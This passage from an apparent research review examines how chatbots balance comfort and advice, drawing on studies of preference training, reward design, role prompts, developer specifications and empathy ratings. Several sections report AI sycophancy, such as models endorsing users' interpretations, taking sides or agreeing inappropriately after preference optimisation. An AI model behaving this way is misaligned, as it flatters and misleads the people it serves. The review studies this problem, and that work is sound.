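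| Fine-tuning, then reward for format and correctness | 26.26 | 1.73 | 22.69 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning, then the new reward | 26.16 | 1.12 | 24.27 | 1.03 |

The new reward lowered bias without reducing proficiency much. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of replies and found the new model's reply more satisfying in 41% of cases and the reply from the model trained on format and correctness more satisfying in 25%.

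These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Adding two examples to the prompt reduced Llama's bias to 0.81, below anything that training achieved, which suggests that the bias depends heavily on the prompt. A dialogue also counts as "unknown" when the model disagrees with one crowd worker, and the counsellors in the grounding study often disagreed with each other. Most importantly, weak knowledge may explain why models are rigid, but not why they would favour advice. It could push a model towards any strategy, and Kang and colleagues found that the strategy was usually reassurance.

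### The pull towards comfort and agreement

Anderson and colleagues argue that preference training pushes models towards validation and agreement. Raters choose the reply that seems most supportive at that moment, and a model trained on their choices may not learn to distinguish supporting a person from endorsing their account. In the case of the lost promotion, raters could approve of both sympathy for the user and criticism of the boss.

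Preference data offers some support for this. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but accepted the user's framing about as often as the rejected ones did.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied human choices in three larger datasets. They scored answers on a scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Raters apparently lean slightly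 towards agreement.

The grading criteria given to an LLM judge can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than that of versions trained with criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so typical criteria may have a smaller effect.

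Models seem to acquire much of their tendency to validate users before preference optimisation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test used the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which GPT-4o scores replies for emotional validation, for avoiding direct guidance and for accepting the user's premise. The table gives the average of four such scores.

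| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-optimised | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all three models, validating the user and avoiding direct guidance became much more common after instruction tuning. Acceptance of the user's premise was already high in the pretrained versions.

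The rise in the benchmark's "indirectness" score after models learn to follow instructions doesn't show that they give less advice. According to *FIGS* (2026), the score covers replies that hedge or suggest, so "You might ask your manager for feedback" could count as indirect even though it is advice. *FIGS* also notes that the validation score responds to any acknowledgement of feelings, even in a reply that goes on to disagree. That is a drawback in a test for flattery, but it makes the score a rough measure of how often replies include validation.

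Yang and colleagues gave the pretrained versions a plain question-and-answer prompt and the later versions a chat format, so the change in format may explain some of the jump. Frontier models already trained with preference optimisation generated many of the instruction-tuning examples, so raters' preferences may reach a new model through examples from an older one.

Recognition of feelings seems to arrive mainly with instruction tuning, but agreement with a user's opinion can grow considerably during preference optimisation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the effect of a user's stated position on OLMo 3.1 32B rose from 19 to 42 points at the same stage.

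### How raters can reward both comfort and advice

A reply can add a sentence of validation before its advice without taking up much space or making the advice less useful. If raters like both comfort and advice, they will tend to prefer a reply that contains both. Asking a question that the person must answer first has a bigger drawback, because it delays the advice. These preferences would produce the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found.

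The combined reply can also win when neither group of raters likes it best. Suppose half the raters want comfort and half want a plan. Those who want comfort choose the validation-only reply over the combined one 60% of the time, but choose the combined reply over the advice-only one 90% of the time. Those who want a plan do the same with the validation-only and advice-only replies swapped. Across all raters, the combined reply then beats each of the others 65% of the time.

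| Comparison (invented figures) | Raters who want comfort | Raters who want a plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reply beats purely validating reply | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Combined reply beats advice-only reply | 90% | 40% | 65% |

Raters choose the combined reply 65% of the time in both comparisons, although each group slightly prefers another reply. Training would then push the chatbot towards giving everyone the combined reply, because the comparisons don't record which group each rater belongs to.

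No one has measured whether real raters divide this way. The example shows only that ordinary preference training could produce both validation and advice without a separate cause for each. Similarly, in the MINT experiments, a reward for general quality greatly increased empathy but only slightly reduced unsolicited advice.

### Changing the reward

If rewards shape the balance between comfort and advice, changing the rewards should change that balance. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a simulated user in place of the rater. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays this user, who has a personality, a problem and a hidden reason for talking. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so asking a question can be rewarded if it leads to a higher final score.

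The training used 500 scenarios and conversations of up to ten turns. In some runs, the model had to write out its thoughts before each reply. The best run combined this with PPO and raised the average final emotion score in test conversations from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. With PPO but no written thoughts, the average score reached 61.7.

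A language model also rated the replies on a scale from solution-oriented (−5) to empathy-oriented (+5). All the trained models moved from the solution side towards empathy, and the best one reached +4.08. But the trained model did not clearly give less advice. On the researchers' frequency scale, "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53, while advice stayed below 1.1 throughout. The advice category covered only advice specific to the person's situation, so it may have missed generic tips. Early in training, advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points on average, but by the end it raised the score.

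The same reward could also produce models that gave different kinds of support. With PPO, the model that wrote out its thoughts did best on depth of empathy and insight, while the one that didn't was best at devising solutions. When Wang and colleagues made the simulated user more reserved and harder to please, the thinking model became worse at devising solutions. They suggest this was because most conversations never reached a point where advice was appropriate.

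DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what gets a good response from DeepSeek-V3. The prompt also included an instruction to make a friend feel better. Because the experiment changed the reward, conversation length and instructions together, its success can't be credited to any one of them.

For Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with two rewards. For empathetic conversations, a judge model inferred what the user was like and what they needed, then gave a point if the reply was better than a reference answer of middling quality. For everyday chat, another judge gave a point if the reply sounded human.

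In one study, fine-tuning a model on example conversations first made it worse at empathy. In a test with fixed conversations, the fine-tuned model won 35.2% of comparisons with the original. Only 4.45% of the examples were high-quality companionship conversations, and role-play dominated the rest, so the result supports the view that models pick up whatever kind of conversation fills their training data. After reinforcement learning, the model won 79.9% of comparisons with the original.

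In a harder test, the models talked to simulated users in 30 scenarios for up to 45 turns. The original model succeeded in none of them, while Echo-N1 succeeded in 14. The overall score rose from 14.77 for the original model to 72.57 for Echo-N1, on a scale where 100 marks the researchers' standard for effective support.

The test also tracked whether each conversation helped the user to think differently, feel understood and act. Echo-N1 made progress on thinking and, to a lesser extent, on action, but its score for feeling understood stayed negative. Even with a reward for empathy, it tended to analyse the problem. The published results don't show why. The judges may have rewarded thoughtful analysis as a form of empathy, or the reward may have been too weak to overcome the model's earlier tendencies.

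Models without these special rewards also did well on the same tests. GPT-4o scored 79.9 on the emotional test used for RLVER, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. Qwen3-235B, a larger relative of Echo-N1's base model, scored 89.58 on the Echo-N1 test. So ordinary training doesn't always leave a model unable to comfort people, at least when other language models do the scoring.

### The missing experiment

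No published study appears to have coded responses from the pretrained, instruction-tuned and preference-optimised versions of one model for emotional and informational support. The developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 have released versions from each stage that such a study could use.

Researchers could give every copy the same few hundred messages. Some would ask for advice, some would say the person only wants to talk, and the rest would be ambiguous, like the promotion message. Coders who didn't know which copy wrote a reply would label each sentence as advice, information, validation, other comfort, endorsement or a question. The researchers would need to report both the share of replies that contain each label and the share of sentences that have it, because instruction tuning might make advice appear in more replies while preference optimisation makes it fill more of each one.

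Each proposed cause should have its main effect at a different stage of training. If the tendency comes mostly from imitating human text, the pretrained model should already give a lot of advice. If it comes from examples that treat every message as a task, advice should increase sharply with instruction tuning, even in replies to messages that don't ask for any. If it comes from raters preferring complete answers, the largest increase should come with preference optimisation.

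Comparing the released copies would show when the change happens, but not which feature of the training data causes it. To find the cause, researchers would have to train new versions from the same starting point. One version could learn from examples in which the assistant listens before advising. Two others could learn from the same people's ratings, given after each reply for one version and at the end of the conversation for the other. Ideally, those people would rate replies to their own problems.

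The pretrained copy doesn't reliably answer messages, so the researchers would have to show it a few sample exchanges first. If those samples contained advice, the model would probably give advice too, and the first measurement would reflect the choice of samples more than anything learned in pretraining.

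## How wording, assigned roles and instructions change the reply

A chatbot that answers distress with a list of suggestions may be unable to comfort people well, or it may be able to but not do so by default. Comparing the same model's replies under different conditions helps to distinguish between these explanations. Chi and colleagues varied whether the person was venting or seeking advice, and what role the prompt gave the model.

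### Three prompts for every post

Researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from venting and advice forums, once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. This gave 8,930 replies. They left out posts containing words such as "vent" or "advice", so the model had to infer from people's writing what they wanted.

An earlier version of the study, *When Support Escalates Distress* (May 2026), used the same design with GPT-5.3. Its friend prompt describes a kind woman called Mana who is loving, validating and "always on my side". Its therapist prompt sets up a practice counselling session for a psychology student and tells the model to output only the words it would say to the client. Besides assigning a role, the friend prompt practically tells the model to take the user's side, and the therapist prompt leaves little room for headings and bullet points. The researchers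 also tried two other therapist prompts, one of which only asked for a calm, thoughtful therapist who was there to support the user. The main results stayed the same, so they don't depend on the practice-session scenario.

In the May version, GPT-5.3 scored each reply from 0 to 4 on six behaviours. The examples below apply them to the promotion message.

| Behaviour | Group | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
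| Emotional validation | Regulation | "After six years, it makes sense that you feel crushed." |
| Calming | Regulation | "Take a slow breath. You don't have to decide anything tonight." |
| Reframing | Regulation | "Budgets and timing often settle these things." |
| Endorsing the person's interpretation | Escalation | "They clearly don't value you." |
| Taking sides morally | Escalation | "It was wrong of them to treat you like that." |
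| Raising the emotional intensity | Escalation | "This is outrageous!" |

The two groups come from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between the groups was only 0.13.

In the September version, the researchers expanded the list to nine behaviours and found three factors. Two are the nearly independent clusters of soothing and agreement, which they call Soothe and Endorse, and the third is called Reframe. Separating Reframe from Soothe matters because a reply can reinterpret someone's situation without comforting them. In the May version, for example, saying "Budgets and timing often settle these things" would raise a reply's regulation score even if the reply never mentioned the person's hurt.

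Neither version has a label for advice. In the May version, a reply can get the highest score for calming by suggesting a breathing exercise, which most coding schemes would classify as advice.

### What the pooled rates leave open

In the September version, soothing behaviours appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. These rates pool all three prompts, and the researchers don't publish separate rates for the default prompt. Two thirds of the replies therefore come from a model told to play a friend or a therapist, though most people don't assign the chatbot a role.

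The pooled rates do set a lower limit for the default rates. The three prompts produced almost equal numbers of replies, so if a behaviour appeared in 80% of all replies and in every friend and therapist reply, its default rate would be 3 × 80% − 200% = 40%. For a behaviour with a pooled rate of 93%, the lower limit is 79%. The true default rates are probably higher, because the role replies are unlikely to have reached 100%, but the published figures don't rule out that chatbots soothe people much less often by default than in the pooled replies.

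The threshold for validation is also low. The first check requires only that the reply refer to the person's emotional state, so "That sounds frustrating" followed by ten suggestions would pass.

### Venting draws more comfort

GPT-5.6's replies scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for soothing when people vented than when they sought advice. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random reply to a venting post would score higher than a random reply to an advice-seeking post about 66% of the time. The model therefore responds to the difference, but the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

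In the May version, GPT-5.3's default replies used words such as "tips", "suggest", "approach" and "key" more often when people sought advice, and words such as "feeling", "sounds", "heavy" and "listen" more often when they vented. Replies to venting posts also used the word "vent" more often, even though the researchers had removed every post that contained it, so the model evidently identified some posts as venting without being told.

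Venting also increased less helpful behaviour. In the default condition, it raised the escalation score by about 0.6 points and the combined regulation score by about 1.6, on scales that appear to run from 0 to 12. Someone who vents about a boss may therefore receive more sympathy, but also more agreement that the boss is at fault. The word counts suggest the same pattern less clearly. Words expressing certainty rose by 0.56 standard deviations, which the researchers interpret as the model endorsing the person's view. But "really" rose by almost as much (0.55), and in "that sounds really hard" it expresses sympathy rather than certainty about the facts.

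Chi and colleagues can't attribute these differences to wording alone, because people vent and seek advice about different things. The venting posts in their collection dealt more with hopelessness, trauma and body image, and the advice-seeking posts more with careers, relationships and money. A model might offer more comfort because the trouble is more painful or harder to solve. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to describe the same event in both styles. They could compare the original promotion message with "They passed me over for promotion again and gave it to someone I trained. How should I raise this with my manager?" Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 synthetic messages with systematic variations for *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, and this kind of design makes such a comparison possible.

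### A friend takes sides and a therapist holds back

Both roles made GPT-5.6 more soothing than it was by default, but endorsement rose when the model played a friend and fell when it played a therapist. In reply to the promotion message, both might say that the hurt makes sense, but the friend would be more likely to add that the boss has no idea what they're doing.

When the researchers adjusted for reply length, the difference in soothing between the friend and therapist roles disappeared, but the differences in reframing and endorsement remained, so length alone does not explain the friend role's tendency to take sides. The researchers report the adjustment only for this comparison, so length might also explain some of the extra soothing that both roles showed over the default.

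The May version suggests that assigning a role changes the reply most when the person's wording hasn't already changed it. According to the published coefficients, the therapist role raised the regulation score by about 1.1 points for advice-seeking posts and about zero for venting posts. The friend role raised it by about 1.7 points for advice-seeking posts and 1.0 for venting posts. The default model already gave people who vented much of the support that the therapist role added for everyone else.

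For venting posts, the therapist role did keep escalation down. Its replies also contained "what", "how" and "curious" far more often than the friend's, which suggests more questions about the person's experience. The friend's replies contained "hey", "honestly" and "here" more often. Someone who asks a chatbot to be a supportive friend because they want to feel understood may also get a reply that is more certain about other people's motives.

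### The default reply looks like a document

Formatting is the clearest sign that the May version defaults to giving information. Its default replies contained far more asterisks, hyphens and bullet points than the friend and therapist replies combined. The difference for asterisks, which produce bold text and lists, was 3.94 standard deviations, so the two groups barely overlap. The default replies also used "if" and "etc" more often, and "you", "feel", "sounds" and "curious" less often.

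These counts don't measure informational support directly, since a reply can offer comfort in a list or nothing but advice in a paragraph. But bullet points are much better suited to presenting options than to expressing sympathy. The same model could write conversational prose, since it did so when a short prompt gave it a role.

Other researchers choose the balance themselves by prompting chatbots to give a particular kind of support. In *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of emotional support from one or more chatbots, one set-up has the first chatbot give advice, referrals and teaching while a second offers empathy, encouragement and validation. In another, both chatbots offer emotional support and the prompt forbids informational support.

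The evidence therefore suggests that recent models can write a comforting reply, but it doesn't show that they write one at the right time. Shaikh and colleagues found that an instruction could make ChatGPT-3.5 ask more questions without much improving when it asked them. Similarly, a prompt that forbids advice would produce the purely validating reply to the promotion message even if the sender wanted a plan for Monday morning.

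### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can build such instructions into a model through training, so that users don't have to supply them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under a rule in the October 2025 version, the assistant should begin conversations about mental health by acknowledging the user's feelings and showing understanding without judgement. It should help the user "feel heard" and explore what they are experiencing, instead of concentrating on "fixing" the problem.

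OpenAI also wants the assistant to provide factual resources or referrals, and to encourage the user to seek more support when appropriate. But the assistant should not diagnose or recommend a specific treatment, and it should not offer unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what the user is going through.

In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user in the United States says they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. The approved reply says sorry, calls the feeling understandable, recommends reaching out to someone, gives emergency contacts and ends by praising the courage it takes to ask for help. This is nearly the same template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in models' replies. Four of the reply's seven sentences and list items direct the person to help elsewhere, so by that count it is more informational than emotional. Few people would object to that in an emergency.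 The example can't be the source of the template, however, because Llama and Qwen models, which other companies train, follow the same order.

Other samples are closer to listening:

- When a user says they feel a little lonely, the approved reply expresses sympathy, offers to talk about that or something else, and asks what would help most right now.
- When a user asks how to starve themselves without anyone noticing, it validates the feelings, rejects the plan and asks permission to suggest alternatives.
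- When a user wonders whether to break up with someone, it asks when their feelings began to change and leaves the decision to them.
- When a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, it sympathises, warns that this could make them lonelier and asks whether they have considered telling their friends how they feel.

The question in the last example is advice, since it suggests something to do. In the loneliness example, the assistant would instead learn from the user's answer what kind of support to give. However, OpenAI offers that question as an example of warmth without excessive closeness, and the mental health rule doesn't require the assistant to ask such a question every time.

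OpenAI also wants the assistant to affirm the feelings of users who may have delusions without affirming ungrounded beliefs. In one approved reply to a stressed user who thinks newscasters are reading their mind, the assistant sympathises with the stress without accepting the belief, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

The mental health rule is a default that users can explicitly override, so someone who writes "skip the sympathy and tell me what to do" should generally get advice. But neither users nor app developers can switch off OpenAI's rule about protecting users' ties with other people, so a user can't get the assistant to encourage isolation by asking it to be more supportive.

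It is unclear how far the mental health rule applies to everyday disappointments. The promotion message includes the word "worthless" but is also an ordinary message about work. If a model treats it as a career question, the preference for listening over fixing may never apply.

OpenAI has continued to revise these rules. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it still describes the Model Spec as a framework for how it wants models to behave. In the October 2025 version, it acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave that way.

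### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is meant to shape Claude's replies as well as explain them to the public.

Anthropic states more specific aims for emotional conversations in *Protecting well being of users*. It wants Claude to respond with empathy, be honest about its limitations as an AI and consider the user's wellbeing. These aims rule out a cold reply and a false claim to share the person's experience, but they don't specify how many suggestions should follow the sympathy. A developer could reasonably think that either the purely validating or the combined reply to the promotion message meets them.

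### Stated aims and measured behaviour

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's default model released on 3 October 2025 reduced replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the results by topic:

| Topic of the test | Replies that followed OpenAI's rules before | After |
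|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% |

These are large improvements on serious problems, but the results measure compliance with safety rules, not the balance between comfort and advice. The update was meant to guide people towards real-world support, which would add information to many replies, so a model could become both safer and more informational. The topics are also far from most everyday distress, and the results don't show how ChatGPT now answers someone who has lost a promotion.

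OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it will add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, but these additions don't cover the balance between advice and emotional support. Anthropic's published evaluations focus on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophancy test can detect a reply that endorses what the user says, but it might not detect one that gives sound advice to someone who only wanted to talk.

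There is a little outside evidence on referrals. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, describes a test in which Claude asked a teenager whether they had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. The reviewers praised Claude for pointing the teenager to people who could help. This referral fits Anthropic's aims, but a coder who counted Claude's reply only as a question would miss it.

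In a 2025 Anthropic analysis of users' conversations with Claude, Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats, typically for safety reasons. Claude will therefore probably not refuse a user who explicitly asks it to listen or to give advice. The analysis doesn't show whether Claude keeps to that request for the rest of the conversation.

### Asking people what they want

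A chatbot could avoid much of the guesswork by asking, "Would you like to think about what to do next, or would you rather just talk about it?" The person could also say which they want without being asked. Both approaches are simple, yet there is surprisingly little direct evidence about either.

Researchers have put more effort into having models infer what support a person wants than into having them ask. The prompt in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) has the model consider the user's characteristics, emotional needs and likely preferences before it chooses one of the eight ESConv strategies. One strategy is to ask a question, but its definition covers questions about the person's problem, not about the support they want. The answers to questions such as "What did your manager tell you?" and "How long ago was this?" may not show whether the person wants advice.

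Chi and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill the gap either, because they removed posts that mentioned venting or advice, which excluded many of the people who had said what they wanted. The teenage father in Star and colleagues' simulation asked for advice and still received a lot of praise, but that is a single case.

No published study appears to have directly compared asking people what they want, inferring it from their message, and giving everyone some advice and some emotional support. Which of the three works best depends partly on how accurate the inference is. If a model guesses correctly for nine in ten people, asking everyone would correct one reply in ten and needlessly delay the other nine. If it guesses correctly for only six in ten, asking would correct four replies and needlessly delay six.

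The harm each mistake does matters too. Someone who wanted comfort may stop talking if they get a list of tips, while someone who wanted tips can easily ask for them after being comforted. If unwanted advice does more harm in this way, a model should ask what the person wants, or start with comfort, even when the person seems somewhat more likely to want advice. The case for asking is weaker if people find the question cold or tiring, or don't know what they want until they have talked for a while.

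A fair test would use people with a current problem of their own and randomly assign them to one of the three approaches. Before the conversation, researchers would ask each person what they wanted, and they would ask again at the end in case it had changed. The chatbot in the inference condition would not see the first answer. A fourth group could state their preference in the first message. Comparing that group with the others would show whether the main difficulty is finding out what people want or acting on it over several turns.

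## What human ratings and automated judges reward

In most evaluations of supportive chatbots, readers or LLM judges score how empathic or good a reply seems, or choose the better of two replies. Few evaluations count the suggestions in a reply or record what the person wanted. These judgments are the usual evidence that chatbots comfort people as well as humans do, and developers can also use them as training rewards. They are a poor measure of the balance between comfort and advice, because a reply can score high for either.

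### High empathy ratings for replies full of advice

In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, a separate group of people rated the replies for empathy. The three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the freelance writers, and ratings of appropriateness followed the same pattern. Raters found the models' replies empathic even though nearly all of them contained advice. The freelancers gave advice about as often, so the difference in ratings did not reflect a difference in how often the two groups advised.

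*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes they found favoured AI-written text, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, a random AI-written reply would outscore a random human one about 65% of the time. A second review, of medical research, found an advantage for AI in 13 of 15 studies. The direction of the effect is well established, but it is less clear what readers are responding to.

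Part of the difficulty is defining "empathy". "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science. When raters call a reply empathetic, some may mean that the writer understood the problem, and others that the writer shared the feeling or wanted to help.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked about these meanings of empathy separately, using only texts that gave advice. The texts came from an earlier study in which people and GPT-4 had each advised a friend facing a possible break-up. The researchers selected the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that readers had found most human-sounding, and 641 people each rated five of them on five-point scales. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for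 detecting the friend's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and for motivation to engage with it (4.23 against 3.92). The two did not differ reliably in how much the writer seemed to share the friend's emotions. A second experiment with 500 people showed the same pattern.

Text written only to give advice can therefore score well on understanding and concern. But GPT-4 was instructed to sound human, so the result may not hold for a chatbot's ordinary style.

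### Knowing that an AI wrote the reply

People's ratings of a reply can depend on who they are told wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. The researchers showed people AI-written replies to the participants' own emotional situations and labeled each reply as written by a human or an AI. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

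*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* varied both the real and the stated author of replies from an online forum. Readers rated ChatGPT's replies 3.25 for empathy on average and physicians' replies 2.60. The real author and the stated author both had large effects, and neither effect depended on the other. Readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's replies that they thought a physician had written.

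The penalty for the AI label varied between experiments by Festor and colleagues. In the first, the label made no reliable difference, but 31% of participants were excluded because they couldn't correctly recall what they had been told. The second experiment repeated the label on every page with an icon. The AI label then lowered satisfaction with the advice from 3.91 to 3.60 and perceived sharing of emotions from 3.41 to 3.08, but had no reliable effect on the other two scores.

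*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when responses were accurately labeled. The AI's responses were better worded, but people felt less heard when they knew a response came from AI, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Ratings also don't settle whose support people would seek, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

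People who confide in ChatGPT know it is an AI, so ratings from readers who don't know who wrote a response probably overstate how empathic ChatGPT seems to its users. The AI label matters less in comparisons between two chatbots, since it would apply to both.

### What lay raters notice

Chi and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers can tell what a reply does. They took 90 of GPT-5.6's replies to 30 Reddit posts, with a default, a friend and a therapist version for each post. Two clinically trained annotators and two LLM judges coded 60 of the replies for the nine behaviours. The 94 lay raters, all US adults, each read one post and its three replies without knowing that a model had written them.

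| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The LLM judges' apparent advantage over the experts on endorsement is misleading. Averaging two experts' ratings removes some of each expert's error, which makes the average easier to agree with.

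Both experts found endorsing behaviour in 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60%, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%. Where both experts found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters also caught 86% of soothing behaviour, but they reported it in 41% of the instances where both experts found none. A study that relied on lay labels could therefore overestimate how much comfort chatbots give.

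Average helpfulness was 2.73 out of 4 for the default replies, 2.87 for the friend role and 2.78 for the therapist role. The friend and therapist scores met the researchers' preset standard for equivalence, a difference of less than half a point. Desirability ratings also showed no reliable difference. Lay raters still identified the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mostly by recognising the therapist. Replies can evidently differ in whether they take the user's side and still seem equally helpful, at least to people reading about someone else's trouble.

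### When LLM judges are reliable

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions from four existing or new sets about these conversations. The table shows agreement on six of the questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the LLM judge.

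| Question about the supporter | Experts with each other (median) | Judge with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Gave emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Validated emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissed emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

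Across all 21 questions, the judge tended to be reliable where the experts were. Both did well on behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as questions and suggestions. The last row is a worrying exception, because a judge that overlooks dismissive replies could pass a chatbot that tells people to stop dwelling on things.

Crowd workers had trouble with the same question. The experts considered one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one thought it validated emotions, one that it encouraged the person to say more, one that it showed understanding and one that it was dismissive. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

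The first two questions in the table come close to measuring the balance between emotional support and practical advice. A researcher could have a judge score each separately, then compare the scores. The scores wouldn't measure how much of the reply each takes up, and they may not separate the two cleanly, because answers to eight of the nine questions in that set overlapped heavily, and those eight must include at least one of these two.

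Agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee agreement with the person who needed support. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the support-seekers themselves for six questions in that set. The crowd's ratings matched these better (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). The researchers suspect that the crowd and the support-seekers were both generous raters. If so, the higher figure reflects their habit of giving high marks more than any shared view of what was supportive.

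### People and models in the same conversations

In *HEART*, judges compared the next messages that people and models had written for the same support conversations, choosing between two at a time. The benchmark defines good support along five dimensions:

- **Human alignment**: the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person might say.
- **Empathic responsiveness**: it acknowledges and validates feelings without judging or minimising them.
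- **Attunement**: it picks up the details and emotional signals in this conversation.
- **Resonance**: it moves the conversation forward, for example with a follow-up question or a concrete next step.
- **Task-following**: it stays within its role, respects safety limits and addresses the person's goals.

The combined reply to the promotion message could score well on empathic responsiveness because of its validation and on resonance because of the meeting it suggests. A reply that asks what the manager said could score equally well on resonance without giving any advice, so a high resonance score doesn't show whether the supporter advised or asked. Kumar and colleagues took their unsolicited advice criterion from a set of questions that treats such advice as a fault, so the same suggestion can raise a reply's score under one rubric and lower it under another.

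The human judges were told to pick the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, and they did not see the rubric's five dimensions. In comparisons between a model and a person, they preferred the model's message 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The LLM judges, which received the rubric, preferred the model's message 53.3% of the time.

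GPT-5 came first on the leaderboard with a rating of 1611.8, followed by Polaris 4.0 with 1604.0. Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, employs some of the benchmark's researchers. Eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human, who was rated 1510.0, and the original ESConv replies came last, at 1343.1. But in the 20 conversations with angry or resistant help-seekers, leading models only matched the average person.

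GPT-5's lead in the total score comes more from handling details and staying on task than from offering comfort. It scored 91.3 out of 100 for attunement and 89.5 for task-following, but only 68.9 for empathic responsiveness and 62.9 for human alignment.

LLM judges agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% in cases where the human judges had no clear consensus. When LLM judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm but generic replies such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." A chatbot trained on their choices could learn to open with a stock phrase even where people would prefer something specific.

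### Why "I see" gets a low score

A counsellor sometimes says only "mm-hm" or "that sounds hard" so the other person can keep talking. In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) studied how often these brief acknowledgements occur in counselling data and how LLM judges score them.

Qi first searched seven datasets for short counsellor turns to which the client replied with more than a few words. Qi then used keyword lists to remove questions, suggestions, greetings and thanks, and GPT-5.4-mini to check each remaining turn in context.

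| Dataset | Source | Counsellor turns | Brief acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI (English) | Transcribed face-to-face sessions | 4,859 | 20.7% |
| KokoroChat (Japanese) | Text role-play by trained counsellors | 237,735 | 4.8% |
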